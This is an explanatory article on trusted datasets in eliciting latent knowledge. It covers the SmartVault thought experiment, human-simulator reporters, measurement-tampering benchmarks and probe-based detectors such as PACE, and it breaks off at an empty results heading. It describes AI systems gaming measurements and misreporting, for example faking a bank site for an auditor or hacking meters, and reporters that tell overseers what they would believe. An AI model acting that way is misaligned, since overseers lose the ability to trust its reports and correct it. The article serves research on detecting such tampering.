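# Trusted examples in eliciting latent knowledge: what they provide and where they fail

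## What is a trusted set, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, posed it under that name in December 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as latent when humans do not observe it directly, whether or not the AI does. The paper defines an honest answer as the value that the system itself treats as most probable, so an honest system can still be wrong.

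Much of the experimental work on ELK starts from a trusted set. These are examples for which the overseer, whoever judges the system's work, is confident of the true answer, or at least confident that nothing has interfered with the evidence. They are nearly always fewer and simpler than the cases the overseer cares about. A method learns from the trusted examples, and the overseer then has to rely on it for the rest.

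### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and is full of sensors and moving parts that can work together in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it. The system's central part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage would look best to a human.

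Some of those sequences end with the diamond replaced by a convincing fake, or with a camera that shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The footage looks like success to the owner, but the predictor had to predict it correctly. It could hardly do that for a theft unless its computation somewhere represented the theft and the trick that hid it from the camera. This is what ARC means by saying the predictor "knows" what happened. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a system that can carry out complex enough plans may get round any number of cameras, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the security system is already in a bad position.

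The proposal was to ask the predictor instead. The developers attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on situations simple enough that people can answer these questions with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude and obvious.

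Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in the robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and reports what a person who saw them would conclude. The two reporters agree wherever people judge correctly. Their answers differ when a theft is good enough to fool a person, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

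Both reporters have the same error on the training examples, so it is not obvious which of them training would produce. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, the simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. Friedl and colleagues later proved a general form of this ambiguity, using the term "evaluation simulator" because the judge need not be a human. The original pair of terms is still used, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a new training method for the same problem.

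### From the worst case to an easier problem

In ARC's method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation in which it would fail. One coherent failure is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely the situation. A failure counts only if the system understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also thought that simple imagined cases would be quicker to work with than experiments.

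Training on easy questions fails this test because it could produce the human simulator. Soon after the report appeared, ARC described the problem in *Prizes for ELK proposals* as unsolved in the worst case, with a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of. ARC added that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

That concession leaves room for easier versions of the problem. The easy questions about the vault already form a trusted set, but later versions assume more about the trusted data or allow a method to fail more often. ARC's 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, assumes a dataset in which the diamond appears safe only because it is safe. The task is then to tell whether a new appearance of safety arises in the same way inside the model. ARC still wanted a solution that would work in the worst case.

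In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) also lowered the standard. They studied a part of ELK that concerns concrete, short-term outcomes tracked by several instruments at once, and they expected that success there would solve "average-case narrow ELK" nearly everywhere. "Average-case" means that a method has to work on the situations that actually arise. "Narrow" restricts the questions to straightforward ones about the world. One of their examples is an AI that runs a power plant and, instead of generating electricity, buys it from elsewhere or hacks the meters. They accept that some tampering will go undetected, as long as detection lets the developers train it away over time. This approach does not suit settings where a single bad action could be catastrophic, and they say that the reliability needed there is an open question.

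Their terms are now standard. A measurement is an observable signal that stands in for the outcome of interest, such as a camera image, a meter reading or the result of a software test. Measurement tampering makes the measurements look good without achieving the outcome. In the trusted set, every measurement agrees with the truth. A trusted example can still record a failure, such as a robber taking the diamond while all the cameras show an empty pedestal. The untrusted set is broader and harder. Some of its examples may involve tampering, and the overseer does not have the true answers.

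An example whose measurements all look good is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. Suppose a programmer wants a function that adds two numbers, and tests it on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A function that doubles the first number passes both tests but is wrong, so it is a fake positive. These labels describe the example itself, unlike the "true positives" and "false positives" of ordinary statistics, which describe a classifier's verdicts.

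### Where the trust comes from

Episodes that people have verified are the most direct source of trusted examples. Roger and colleagues describe an AI that learns first by imitating human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning that rewards good measurements. Before the reinforcement learning, people understand what the system is doing well enough to rule out tampering, so they can set those episodes aside as trusted. Afterwards, the behaviour may be too hard to follow. This method takes time from people who understand the actions and their effects, and it is limited to behaviour simple enough for them to understand. The trusted set also predates the training most likely to produce tampering.

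Labels for easy questions cost less and contain fewer errors than labels for hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, worked with questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level mathematics and physics, and treated the simpler ones as those that people can label well. They cite evidence that even people who have doctorates, or are studying for one, get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. Hard questions are also scarcer, and one of their collections has 1,143 high-school questions but only 603 college ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) looks for the most accurate classifier that a given labelling budget can produce. But easy labels cover only questions that people could already answer, and their lower cost doesn't show whether they help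 with the hard ones.

Trust can also depend on the context in which a model answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, the model follows a rule on "Bob" prompts that adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so it accepts 20 + 30 = 60 and rejects 50. The "Alice" prompts are the trusted contexts. A method can learn from them how the model represents a correct answer, and the experimenters can then test it on the "Bob" prompts.

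In the laboratory, experimenters know which contexts make a model answer truthfully, because they decided when it would err. Outside the laboratory, as Mallen and colleagues point out, nobody has labels for which examples make a model track the truth. An overseer falls back on easy examples, where it can check whether the model answered correctly, so in practice finding truthful contexts is about as hard as getting reliable labels for easy examples. Research on the harder cases still depends on models built for the purpose. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) combines three training techniques to produce a model that withholds its latent knowledge in a task about code vulnerabilities and resists the elicitation methods tried on it.

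### Probes and how to score them

Many of these methods use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes at its intermediate layers while it processes an input. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here the *z*'s are the activations and the *w*'s are the weights. The developers choose the weights so that the score separates true from false, or safe from unsafe, on the trusted set. This doesn't require changing the model. It could help with ELK because the activations may still contain the right answer when the model's output is wrong.

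The usual metric for such a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. In tampering detection, the real positives are the positive examples and the fake positives are the negative ones. Suppose a detector gives three real positives the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three fake positives the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, where higher means more likely to be genuine. The real positive scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Chance gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the fakes higher.

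Roger and colleagues leave out every example with a bad measurement because they are concerned with work that looks good but isn't. They can compute the AUROC without choosing a cut-off, but anyone who uses the detector has to choose one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector above would accept the fake at 0.6 and reject the genuine example at 0.4, and no other cut-off would sort all six correctly. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common fakes are, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 could still raise mostly false alarms if only one example in a thousand were fake.

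### Why the trusted set holds no labelled tampering

Computing this AUROC requires fake positives with known labels, which experimenters have because they constructed the examples. If the detector were trained on some of these, the problem would look much more like ordinary classification. Roger and colleagues rule this out for two reasons.

One reason not to rely on known examples of tampering is that the overseer needs a way to identify them. To know that an outcome failed when every measurement looks good, the overseer must have used some further check, such as a person's careful inspection. That check is itself a measurement, and a more capable system might fool it too. Roger and colleagues wanted methods that would still work if that happened. The other reason is that convincing tampering may be too hard to stage. People would have to defeat all of their own instruments at once and still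 understand the situation well enough to be sure what really happened.

Examples of partial tampering, in which only some of the measurements are falsified, are easier to produce than examples of full tampering. Roger and colleagues think people could probably produce them, and say they left them out of the trusted set mostly for simplicity.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered staged tampering in the vault, in which a trusted human operates the machinery, tries to fool other humans who are watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while a watcher who considers only three others sees nothing wrong. Training on the operator's labels would penalise a reporter that copies the watcher, but not one that copies an extremely thorough human who checks all hundred. That second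 reporter would pass the training and still miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through some physical effect no human understands. Staged examples therefore extend the trusted set only to tampering that humans can devise.

A trusted set's coverage is the extent to which it includes the kinds of input, behaviour and internal computation that occur in use. Size is a poor guide to coverage. Ten thousand ordinary nights at the vault, all with a working camera, contain no variation in whether the camera works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for the case in which people correctly understand only some of an AI's behaviour. The ambiguity about the rest disappears if the behaviour they understand varies enough in the features that matter.

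## What does a perfectly clean trusted set leave undecided?

A trusted set doesn't determine how a detector trained on it will behave elsewhere, even if every example is free of tampering and correctly labeled, and the overseer can have unlimited examples. Without tampering, the outcome and the measurements always agree, so a detector that tracks the outcome and one that only reads the measurements give the same answers on the trusted set.

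### Two rules with the same loss

Let *y* be 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Let *a* be 1 if all the measurements look good and 0 if any of them looks bad. During training, the developers adjust a detector *f* to reduce its loss, the average penalty for the gap between its output and the label:

loss(*f*) = average of penalty(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the trusted examples *x*

In a clean trusted set, *y* = *a* for every example, so the developers could replace *y* with *a* in this formula without changing the result. A team trying to teach "the diamond is in the vault" would therefore do the same calculation, and get the same detector, as a team trying to teach "all the measurements look good."

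The outcome rule accepts an example when the outcome occurred, and the measurement rule accepts it when all the measurements look good. Both have zero loss on a clean trusted set. Another thousand trusted examples would add no errors to either, and both would score perfectly on trusted examples held out from training. Only an example with *y* ≠ *a* could distinguish them, and a clean trusted set has none.

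In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and measures its effect on probes. Training still returns one detector, and there may even be a single best fit, but no one can tell from the labels whether its score means "the outcome occurred" or "the measurements look good".

Ordinary machine learning has a broader version of the problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Its examples, which include medical imaging, language processing and genomics, showed that such predictors can behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that any training that measures error only on examples from the original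 setting is underspecified by definition. A hospital with an underspecified image classifier can collect some labelled scans from its own patients to see which version fails, but in ELK the overseer can't supply the labels needed to tell the predictors apart.

### The tie in numbers

Roger and colleagues' 2023 vault benchmark turns ARC's story into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber then take several actions that can change the list. Afterwards, three measurements record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber then removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, so all three measurements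 look good.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for these actions, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones, which can. The trusted set has 5,000 programs, which use only the easy templates, and the untrusted set has 20,000. Drawing more trusted programs from the easy templates would not produce one on which the two rules disagree.

| Programs | Number | Outcome rule | Measurement rule |
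|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond safe | 2,500 | accept | accept |
| Trusted, diamond gone | 2,500 | reject | reject |
| Untrusted, real positive | 8,000 | accept | accept |
| Untrusted, fake positive | 2,000 | reject | accept |
| Untrusted, some measurements bad | 3,000 | reject | reject |
| Untrusted, all measurements bad | 7,000 | reject | reject |

(The outcome rule's verdicts in the last two rows assume that the diamond is gone whenever a measurement looks bad, which is almost always the case.)

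The measurement rule is right about 18,000 of the 20,000 untrusted programs, or 90%. All its mistakes are fake positives. It accepts all 10,000 programs that look good on every measurement, but the diamond is missing in 2,000 of them. Because it gives these 10,000 programs the same score, every comparison between a real and a fake positive is a tie, and its AUROC is 0.5. The outcome rule rejects the 2,000 fakes and has an AUROC of 1.

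Other rules besides these two fit the trusted set. If no trusted program overwrites Python's print function, a detector could reject every program that does and otherwise follow the measurements. It would also score perfectly on the trusted set, but it would catch only some of the fakes. A detector with a perfect score on trusted data can therefore be useless, perfect or somewhere in between at catching fakes.

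### Easy questions and truthful contexts

The same tie arises when the trusted set consists of easy questions with reliable answers. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a careful engineer would conclude. These predictions differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the engineer would want help.

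Friedl and colleagues prove that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the training method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes under other conditions, and that the method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally on the training data over the others. It therefore doesn't apply to a method that favors the honest system, and it doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator. It also assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables. An AI whose concepts don't match human ones would raise a further difficulty.

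Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained on "Alice" prompts, where the model answers truthfully, could learn either the correct answer or "what the model will output". On "Bob" prompts, where the model accepts 20 + 30 = 60, a probe that had learned the correct answer would give that sum a low score, and one that had learned the output would give it a high score. A probe that learned the wrong rule can therefore do worse here than in the vault. Where the model's answer is the opposite of the truth, a probe that follows the output ranks false statements above true ones, so its AUROC falls towards 0 rather than 0.5.

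### What can break the tie

A bias toward simpler rules might break the tie. Neural network training doesn't select at random among the rules that fit the data, and developers can add a penalty for complexity. Christiano and colleagues gave a reason this might favour honesty. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything in the vault, whereas the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's computation. But the human model has a fixed size, while the translation can grow with the predictor, so past some point simulating the human is simpler. For example, if the predictor works with atoms or fields, finding out how many people are in a room may take a very long calculation.

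A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a translator may be able to look up the result, while a simulator has to work out what a human would conclude from the footage. The penalty helps only if the training questions require so much reasoning that simulating the human takes a lot of computation. In the benchmark, Roger and colleagues expected plain training on the trusted set to work when the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurements and the untrusted examples aren't too different from the trusted ones. Following one object through a list may well be easier than predicting the results of three tests on it, but there is no assurance that the truth about a large factory or a financial plan is easier to compute than the measurements.

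The model's internal representations contain information that its inputs and outputs don't. A predictor may work out that the diamond is gone before it works out what the camera will show, so a detector that reads only the early part of the computation could find the truth before the measurements are available to copy. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth in both contexts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. They therefore proposed using the earliest layer at which a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's gain in AUROC over chance on the trusted examples.

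The order of computation can also favour the wrong rule. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if the theft can go unnoticed. Once the camera is disabled, a human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter rewarded for stopping early could learn to answer as soon as either the human's belief or the diamond's fate is settled, and it would then report that the diamond is safe. Internal representations can also contain both the truth and how things appear. Roger and colleagues trained their models to predict the measurements, so the activations were certain to contain a direction for "all the measurements look good", whether or not they also contained one for the truth.

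Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize competition tried to combine simplicity and internal structure. *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and gives a counterexample to each main family. One proposal assumed that small changes in the world should usually cause small changes in an honest answer. For example, a robber might commit a series of thefts, raising a fake screen in front of the camera twice as fast each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator reports a theft every time, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" at the tenth. Penalising abrupt changes would favour the direct translator, provided that the predictor represents similar worlds in similar ways. If the predictor represented the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" would be a tiny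 change to the representation but a large change to the world, and the penalty could fall on the direct translator.

Unlabelled untrusted data gives the learner examples on which the rules can disagree. The overseer doesn't know which of the 10,000 good-looking vault programs are fake, but does know what the measurement rule outputs for each of them. A method can therefore look for a detector that agrees with the trusted labels and differs from the measurement rule on some untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues contrast this with domain adaptation, the field that studies how to transfer a classifier from a labelled setting to an unlabelled one. Domain adaptation works poorly when the labelled data allows two generalizations, and they hoped that the measurements on untrusted examples would help a method avoid the wrong one. But there are countless ways to divide 10,000 programs in two, and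 a detector that separates long programs from short ones could satisfy both conditions. Some methods learn several rules that fit the trusted set and disagree elsewhere, which exposes the ambiguity, but someone still has to choose which rule to use.

Several measurements can help with that choice, because tampering may only partly succeed. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings contradict each other. The 3,000 untrusted vault programs with mixed measurements contain this kind of evidence, and the overseer can identify them without knowing where the diamond is. A detector that learns what partial tampering looks like might also recognise complete tampering. Roger and colleagues also point out that measurements can agree for different reasons. In a real positive, they agree because they all detect the same diamond, as in the trusted set. In a fake positive, something else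 makes them agree, and the model's computation may reflect the difference. A single yes-or-no measurement can't provide either kind of evidence, but a single camera can, because the many parts of a video have to be consistent.

Roger and colleagues call these arguments speculative. Some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. Measurements can also disagree without any tampering. For example, a program with an unintentional bug often passes some tests and fails others. And if thieves as well as the AI may tamper with the cameras, signs of an attempt don't show whether it succeeded or the AI prevented it.

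The most direct remedy is to label a few cases in which the rules differ. If the overseer added 50 labelled fake positives to the 5,000 trusted programs, the measurement rule would make 50 errors and the outcome rule none. Jayabahu notes that, for probes, such cases rule out one wrong reading but don't identify a unique right one. A detector that follows the measurements except for the kinds of tampering found in those 50 programs would also make no errors. Such labels are scarce for the same reasons that the trusted set contains no tampering, although better instruments sometimes provide them. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. After that, anyone could check the earlier inferences against observation.

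### Whether to rely on the tie breaking the right way

ARC's worst-case standard requires a method to work even when the wrong rule is the easier one to learn. ARC's counterexamples show that each tie-breaker depends on some fact about the model, such as how complex its picture of the world is or in what order it computes things. A good score on trusted data doesn't establish that fact, so a developer who relies on simplicity is relying on something they haven't checked. This would matter most for systems that outperform people, because their picture of the world may differ most from ours and their mistakes would be hardest to notice. Christiano and colleagues still thought a method might meet this standard, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at perhaps 50%.

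When an honest reporter and a human simulator both fit the trusted data, many researchers expect training to produce the honest reporter. The essay *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives its author's impression that a large share of optimists about alignment expect some strategy to make sufficiently smart models report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss. Its author wanted to look for the simplest case in which this seems hard before concluding that the whole problem is hard. Even ARC expects some cases to be easy. It described a small grid world in which a robot can push rocks and a diamond, two cameras detect colours and a pressure plate measures weight. ARC saw very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn there, and thought that simply training a classifier should work.

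Experiments at the nonprofit Redwood Research, where Roger and colleagues built their benchmark, and at EleutherAI, the research group behind the "Alice" and "Bob" models, start from this possibility. If real models favour the right rule often enough, a detector can help without being perfect. Suppose a detector ranks the 10,000 good-looking vault programs, 2,000 of which are fakes, and the overseer discards the 2,000 most suspicious. If 1,500 of those are fakes, 500 remain among the other 8,000 programs, and the share of fakes falls from 20% to about 6%. Roger and colleagues thought it plausible that filtering out a fixed percentage like this would be enough in practice. For Mallen and colleagues, a method can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the model's output or a human's judgment, as long as it makes its mistakes on different questions.

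The two positions differ mainly on the 500 fakes that remain. If they remain by chance, further filtering and retraining can reduce their number. If they are a kind of tampering the detector can't recognise, a system that searches for plans with good scores will tend to find more of them, and the share measured on a fixed dataset will be too optimistic. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their experiments tried to evade detection.

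Experiments can't directly refute the worst-case view, because it is partly a choice of standard. A good argument that the feared cases can't occur would count against it, and ARC's method allows the builder to make one. The builder might argue, for example, that human concepts stay easy to locate inside a model however capable it becomes. Repeated success on models that know more than their overseers would also count against the view. Success in a grid world counts for little, because both sides expect it. The standard would also lose its practical value if some case defeated every method anyone could devise, because developers would then have to use a method that falls short of the standard or use none at all.

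The empirical view is easier to test by experiment. It would be in doubt if training produced the wrong rule more often as models became more capable, or if detectors with equal scores on trusted data gave very different results elsewhere and nobody could tell in advance which to use. Mallen and colleagues found some evidence of the second problem. Their supervised probes' performance on easy, truthful examples was a poor predictor of their performance on hard, untruthful ones. Choosing an early layer helped, but that choice relies on a pattern in the models they tested. The evidence against the empirical view would be stronger still if a detector separated real from fake positives in a fixed dataset but stopped doing so once developers trained a system against its outputs.

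## How are tampering detectors built from verified episodes?

A detector that tracks the outcome and one that only reads the measurements can both fit a clean trusted set, so a method needs further information to choose between them. Roger and colleagues built four text datasets for their 2023 benchmark to test whether the measurements on untrusted examples could provide this information. They withheld those examples' true labels from the detectors.

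Most of the detectors start from a language model that already predicts the measurements well, in the hope that they can learn to infer the outcome from its activations with a little more training.

### The four datasets

A vault program counts as trusted if it uses only the easy templates. Each program combines one to four actions by the protector with three to five by the robber. Roger and colleagues made eight versions of this dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard actions, and averaged their results across them.

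In the generated stories, an AI has to earn a given profit by a deadline. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote the stories, each of which ends once the AI has explained its plan. GPT-4 also supplied the measurements by predicting what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. A measurement is good only if the auditor finds the required profit and nothing suspicious. The true label is GPT-4's judgment of whether the account would really hold the money.

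In one fake positive, an AI that must make $5 billion in two months copies the bank's website, emails the auditor a false address for it, and prepares synthetic voices for invented customers. The trusted stories come from a narrower set of prompts, contain no such schemes, and use very simple English. The untrusted stories also include distractions, such as AIs that make their money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering with the audit but isn't, and outsiders who try to convince the auditor that the AI has failed.

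Roger and colleagues admit that the text properties dataset is very artificial. Each input contains a passage and a numbered list of conditions, with changes to make to the passage if a condition holds. The last condition calls for adding expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. One language model makes the changes, and GPT-4 then checks the new text for positive emotions, predictions and film references. Those checks are the measurements, and the question is whether the original passage met the last condition.

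One fake positive is a patent text about a Stirling engine. Its technical tone triggers "hopeful and happy anticipation", its scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers a reference to an action film, so all three measurements look good. Trusted inputs draw on a separate set of conditions and never use the fifteen changes that resemble the three real ones.

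The function correctness dataset is the closest to a problem developers face now. Each input contains a programming problem, five to ten tests, and a function that may or may not solve the problem. The measurements are the test results, and the outcome is whether the function is correct. An AI wrote the incorrect functions, aiming to fail some of the tests but not all. A function is trusted if it has four lines or fewer.

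Short functions can be wrong and still pass some tests, so Roger and colleagues removed those from the dataset. This filtering makes the trusted set clean, but to do the same, an overseer without the answers would have to read every short function and judge it correctly. The inputs also include the tests, which is unrealistic for now but stands in for a more capable model that can predict how people will test its work.

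| Training data | Total | Trusted | Real positives (untrusted) | Fake positives (untrusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 25,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | about 420 | about 610 | about 500 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | about 1,330 | about 1,060 | about 110 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | about 11,360 | about 40,900 | about 5,100 |

The remaining examples are untrusted and have at least one bad measurement. Results on the stories and the text properties are less certain than the others because these datasets are small. The stories' test set has only about 90 fakes.

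The vault's test set also omits cases where the diamond is safe but someone has tampered with the vault so that at least one measurement would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. Roger and colleagues kept these cases in the training data but didn't score detectors on them. They reasoned that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both remove an AI's incentive to tamper, so it doesn't matter which of the two a method finds. A high score on the vault therefore doesn't show that a detector tracks where the diamond is, because it may be detecting only tampering.

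### The measurement predictor

Roger and colleagues begin by training a language model on the trusted set *T* and the untrusted set *U* together. The model outputs a probability *f*ᵢ for each measurement *m*ᵢ, and another probability, *f*₀, that all of them are good. As before, *a* is 1 if all the measurements look good and 0 otherwise. The loss is

loss = average over *T* and *U* of [0.3 × penalty(*f*₀(*x*), *a*) + 0.7 × average over *i* of penalty(*f*ᵢ(*x*), *m*ᵢ)]

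The penalty is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong one.

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues used the smallest model that could predict the measurements accurately, or nearly so. These ranged from a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model for the vault to a 7-billion-parameter MPT model for the text properties, and all were small even in 2023. A stronger model could have answered some of the questions directly, as GPT-4 did when it labelled the stories. They ruled this out because they care about cases where a model can learn more from the evidence than people can. A model trained on human writing would then probably answer with what humans would think, because that writing contains no examples of the same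 question answered with superhuman understanding.

The predictor is itself a simple detector, with *f*₀ as its score. It ranks real positives above fakes if it is less confident when tampering makes the measurements look good. Training discourages this difference in confidence, because the correct prediction for a fake is also that every measurement will look good.

To find out how well a detector could do, Roger and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the predictor's activations with the true labels. This probe, which they call the ground-truth probe, gives a ceiling on how well any linear probe on that model could be expected to do. Fine-tuning the whole model on the true labels gives a looser ceiling, because the model might learn new representations during fine-tuning.

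### Six ways to turn the predictor into a detector

All the detectors minimise the same kind of penalty, but they differ in the examples they train on and the label they predict.

| Detector | Training examples | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning | Trusted | All measurements good |
| Trusted probe | Trusted | All measurements good |
| Evidence-of-tampering probe | Trusted, plus untrusted with mixed measurements | Measurements agree |
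| Dirtiness probe | Trusted and untrusted, all measurements good | Example is trusted |
| Probe after concept erasure | Trusted, with one direction removed from the activations | All measurements good |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Trusted, plus untrusted with a bad measurement | All measurements good |

Trusted fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of a pretrained language model. It uses nothing from the untrusted set, so it depends entirely on the outcome being easier for the model to learn than the measurements.

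The trusted probe method keeps the measurement predictor fixed and trains a new linear probe on its activations at the last position in the text, where the model predicts *f*₀. Roger and colleagues hoped that the predictor would represent the outcome clearly enough for the new probe to detect it. But the direction that represents "all measurements good" also fits the trusted labels.

The evidence-of-tampering probe learns to separate untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other from the whole trusted set, which contains no tampering. In the vault, such a contradiction nearly always means that somebody tampered. The method assumes that the predictor represents successful tampering similarly to tampering that only partly worked.

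In the earlier fake positive, the protector rewrites the shine and description functions and a hard rock replaces the diamond. Suppose that in another program the protector rewrites only the shine function, and the robber leaves nothing hard or labelled "Diamond" behind. The shine measurement looks good and the other two look bad, so this program is one of the 3,000 with mixed measurements, and the probe learns to give it a low score. If rewriting a function leaves a similar mark on the activations in both programs, the probe also gives the fake a low score, although its training data contains no fakes. In a real positive where the protector adds some shiny glass and the robber takes only the glass, the protector rewrites nothing, and the score should stay high.

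The trusted and mixed programs also differ in ways unrelated to tampering. For example, the trusted ones use only easy templates, so the probe could learn to recognise hard templates instead of tampering. It would then give low scores to both real and fake positives, since both can contain hard templates.

The dirtiness probe learns to separate good-looking trusted examples from good-looking untrusted ones, assuming that the fakes differ more from the trusted examples than the genuine positives do. In the vault, 8,000 of the 10,000 programs it learns to label untrusted are genuine. Training penalises uncertain predictions on these as much as on the fakes, so the probe helps only if the fakes are easier to tell from trusted programs than the genuine ones are.

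Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, removes the direction for "all measurements good" before it fits a probe to the trusted set. Let *d* be the average activation vector of the good-looking untrusted examples minus the average for the other untrusted examples, and let *n* be *d* scaled to length 1. As Roger and colleagues define it, the erasure replaces each activation vector *z* with

π(*z*) = *z* − ⟨*z*, *n*⟩*n*

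where ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ is how far *z* extends along *n*. After this, the good-looking and bad-looking untrusted examples have the same average, and no linear probe can use the measurements to separate them.

A simplified case with two activations shows why this can work. Suppose the first activation is 1 if the measurements look good and −1 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the diamond is present and −1 otherwise. The 8,000 real positives are at (1, 1), the 2,000 fakes, including the one from the example above, are at (1, −1), and the 10,000 programs with a bad measurement are at (−1, −1). The good-looking programs average (1, 0.6), so *d* is (2, 1.6). Erasing that direction leaves one dimension, in which the real positives are at 0.16, the bad-looking programs at −0.16 and the fakes at −1.41.

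If the trusted programs have the same activations, then after the erasure those with a safe diamond are at 0.16 and those without one are at −0.16. A probe fitted to them treats higher values as safer and places the fakes far on the unsafe side. Before the erasure, a probe could have fitted the trusted set using the first activation alone and given real and fake positives the same score.

The method depends on fakes being common enough. A fifth of the good-looking programs in this example are fakes, so the gap between the two trusted groups is a fifth of the gap between real positives and fakes. With fewer fakes the trusted groups move closer together, and with none they coincide. Roger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the ratio of fakes to real positives in the vault data. PACE beat the evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes when fakes were relatively common, but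 those two probes remained accurate across the whole range. A developer doesn't know the share of fakes in advance, which favours the steadier methods or a combination of several.

Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole predictor. It still trains the predictor to predict individual measurements on all the examples, but it trains *f*₀ only on trusted examples and on untrusted ones with at least one bad measurement. (One passage in the paper describes the opposite exclusion, but the equation and the appendix both match the description here.) Suppose the predictor computes whether the diamond is present and, separately, whether someone has tampered with each measurement. On the examples used to train *f*₀, it can predict correctly from the diamond's presence alone. Training may therefore weaken the connection from the signs of tampering to *f*₀ while preserving the one from the diamond.

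That explanation assumes a particular arrangement inside the model. If the predictor instead computes the three measurements and then checks whether all are good, *f*₀ still fits every example it trains on, so training wouldn't be expected to weaken the connection. An experiment on the vault also counts against the explanation, because training only the *f*₀ part, without the individual measurements, gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the full method. Roger and colleagues conclude that their explanation probably isn't why the method works.

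### How well the detectors worked

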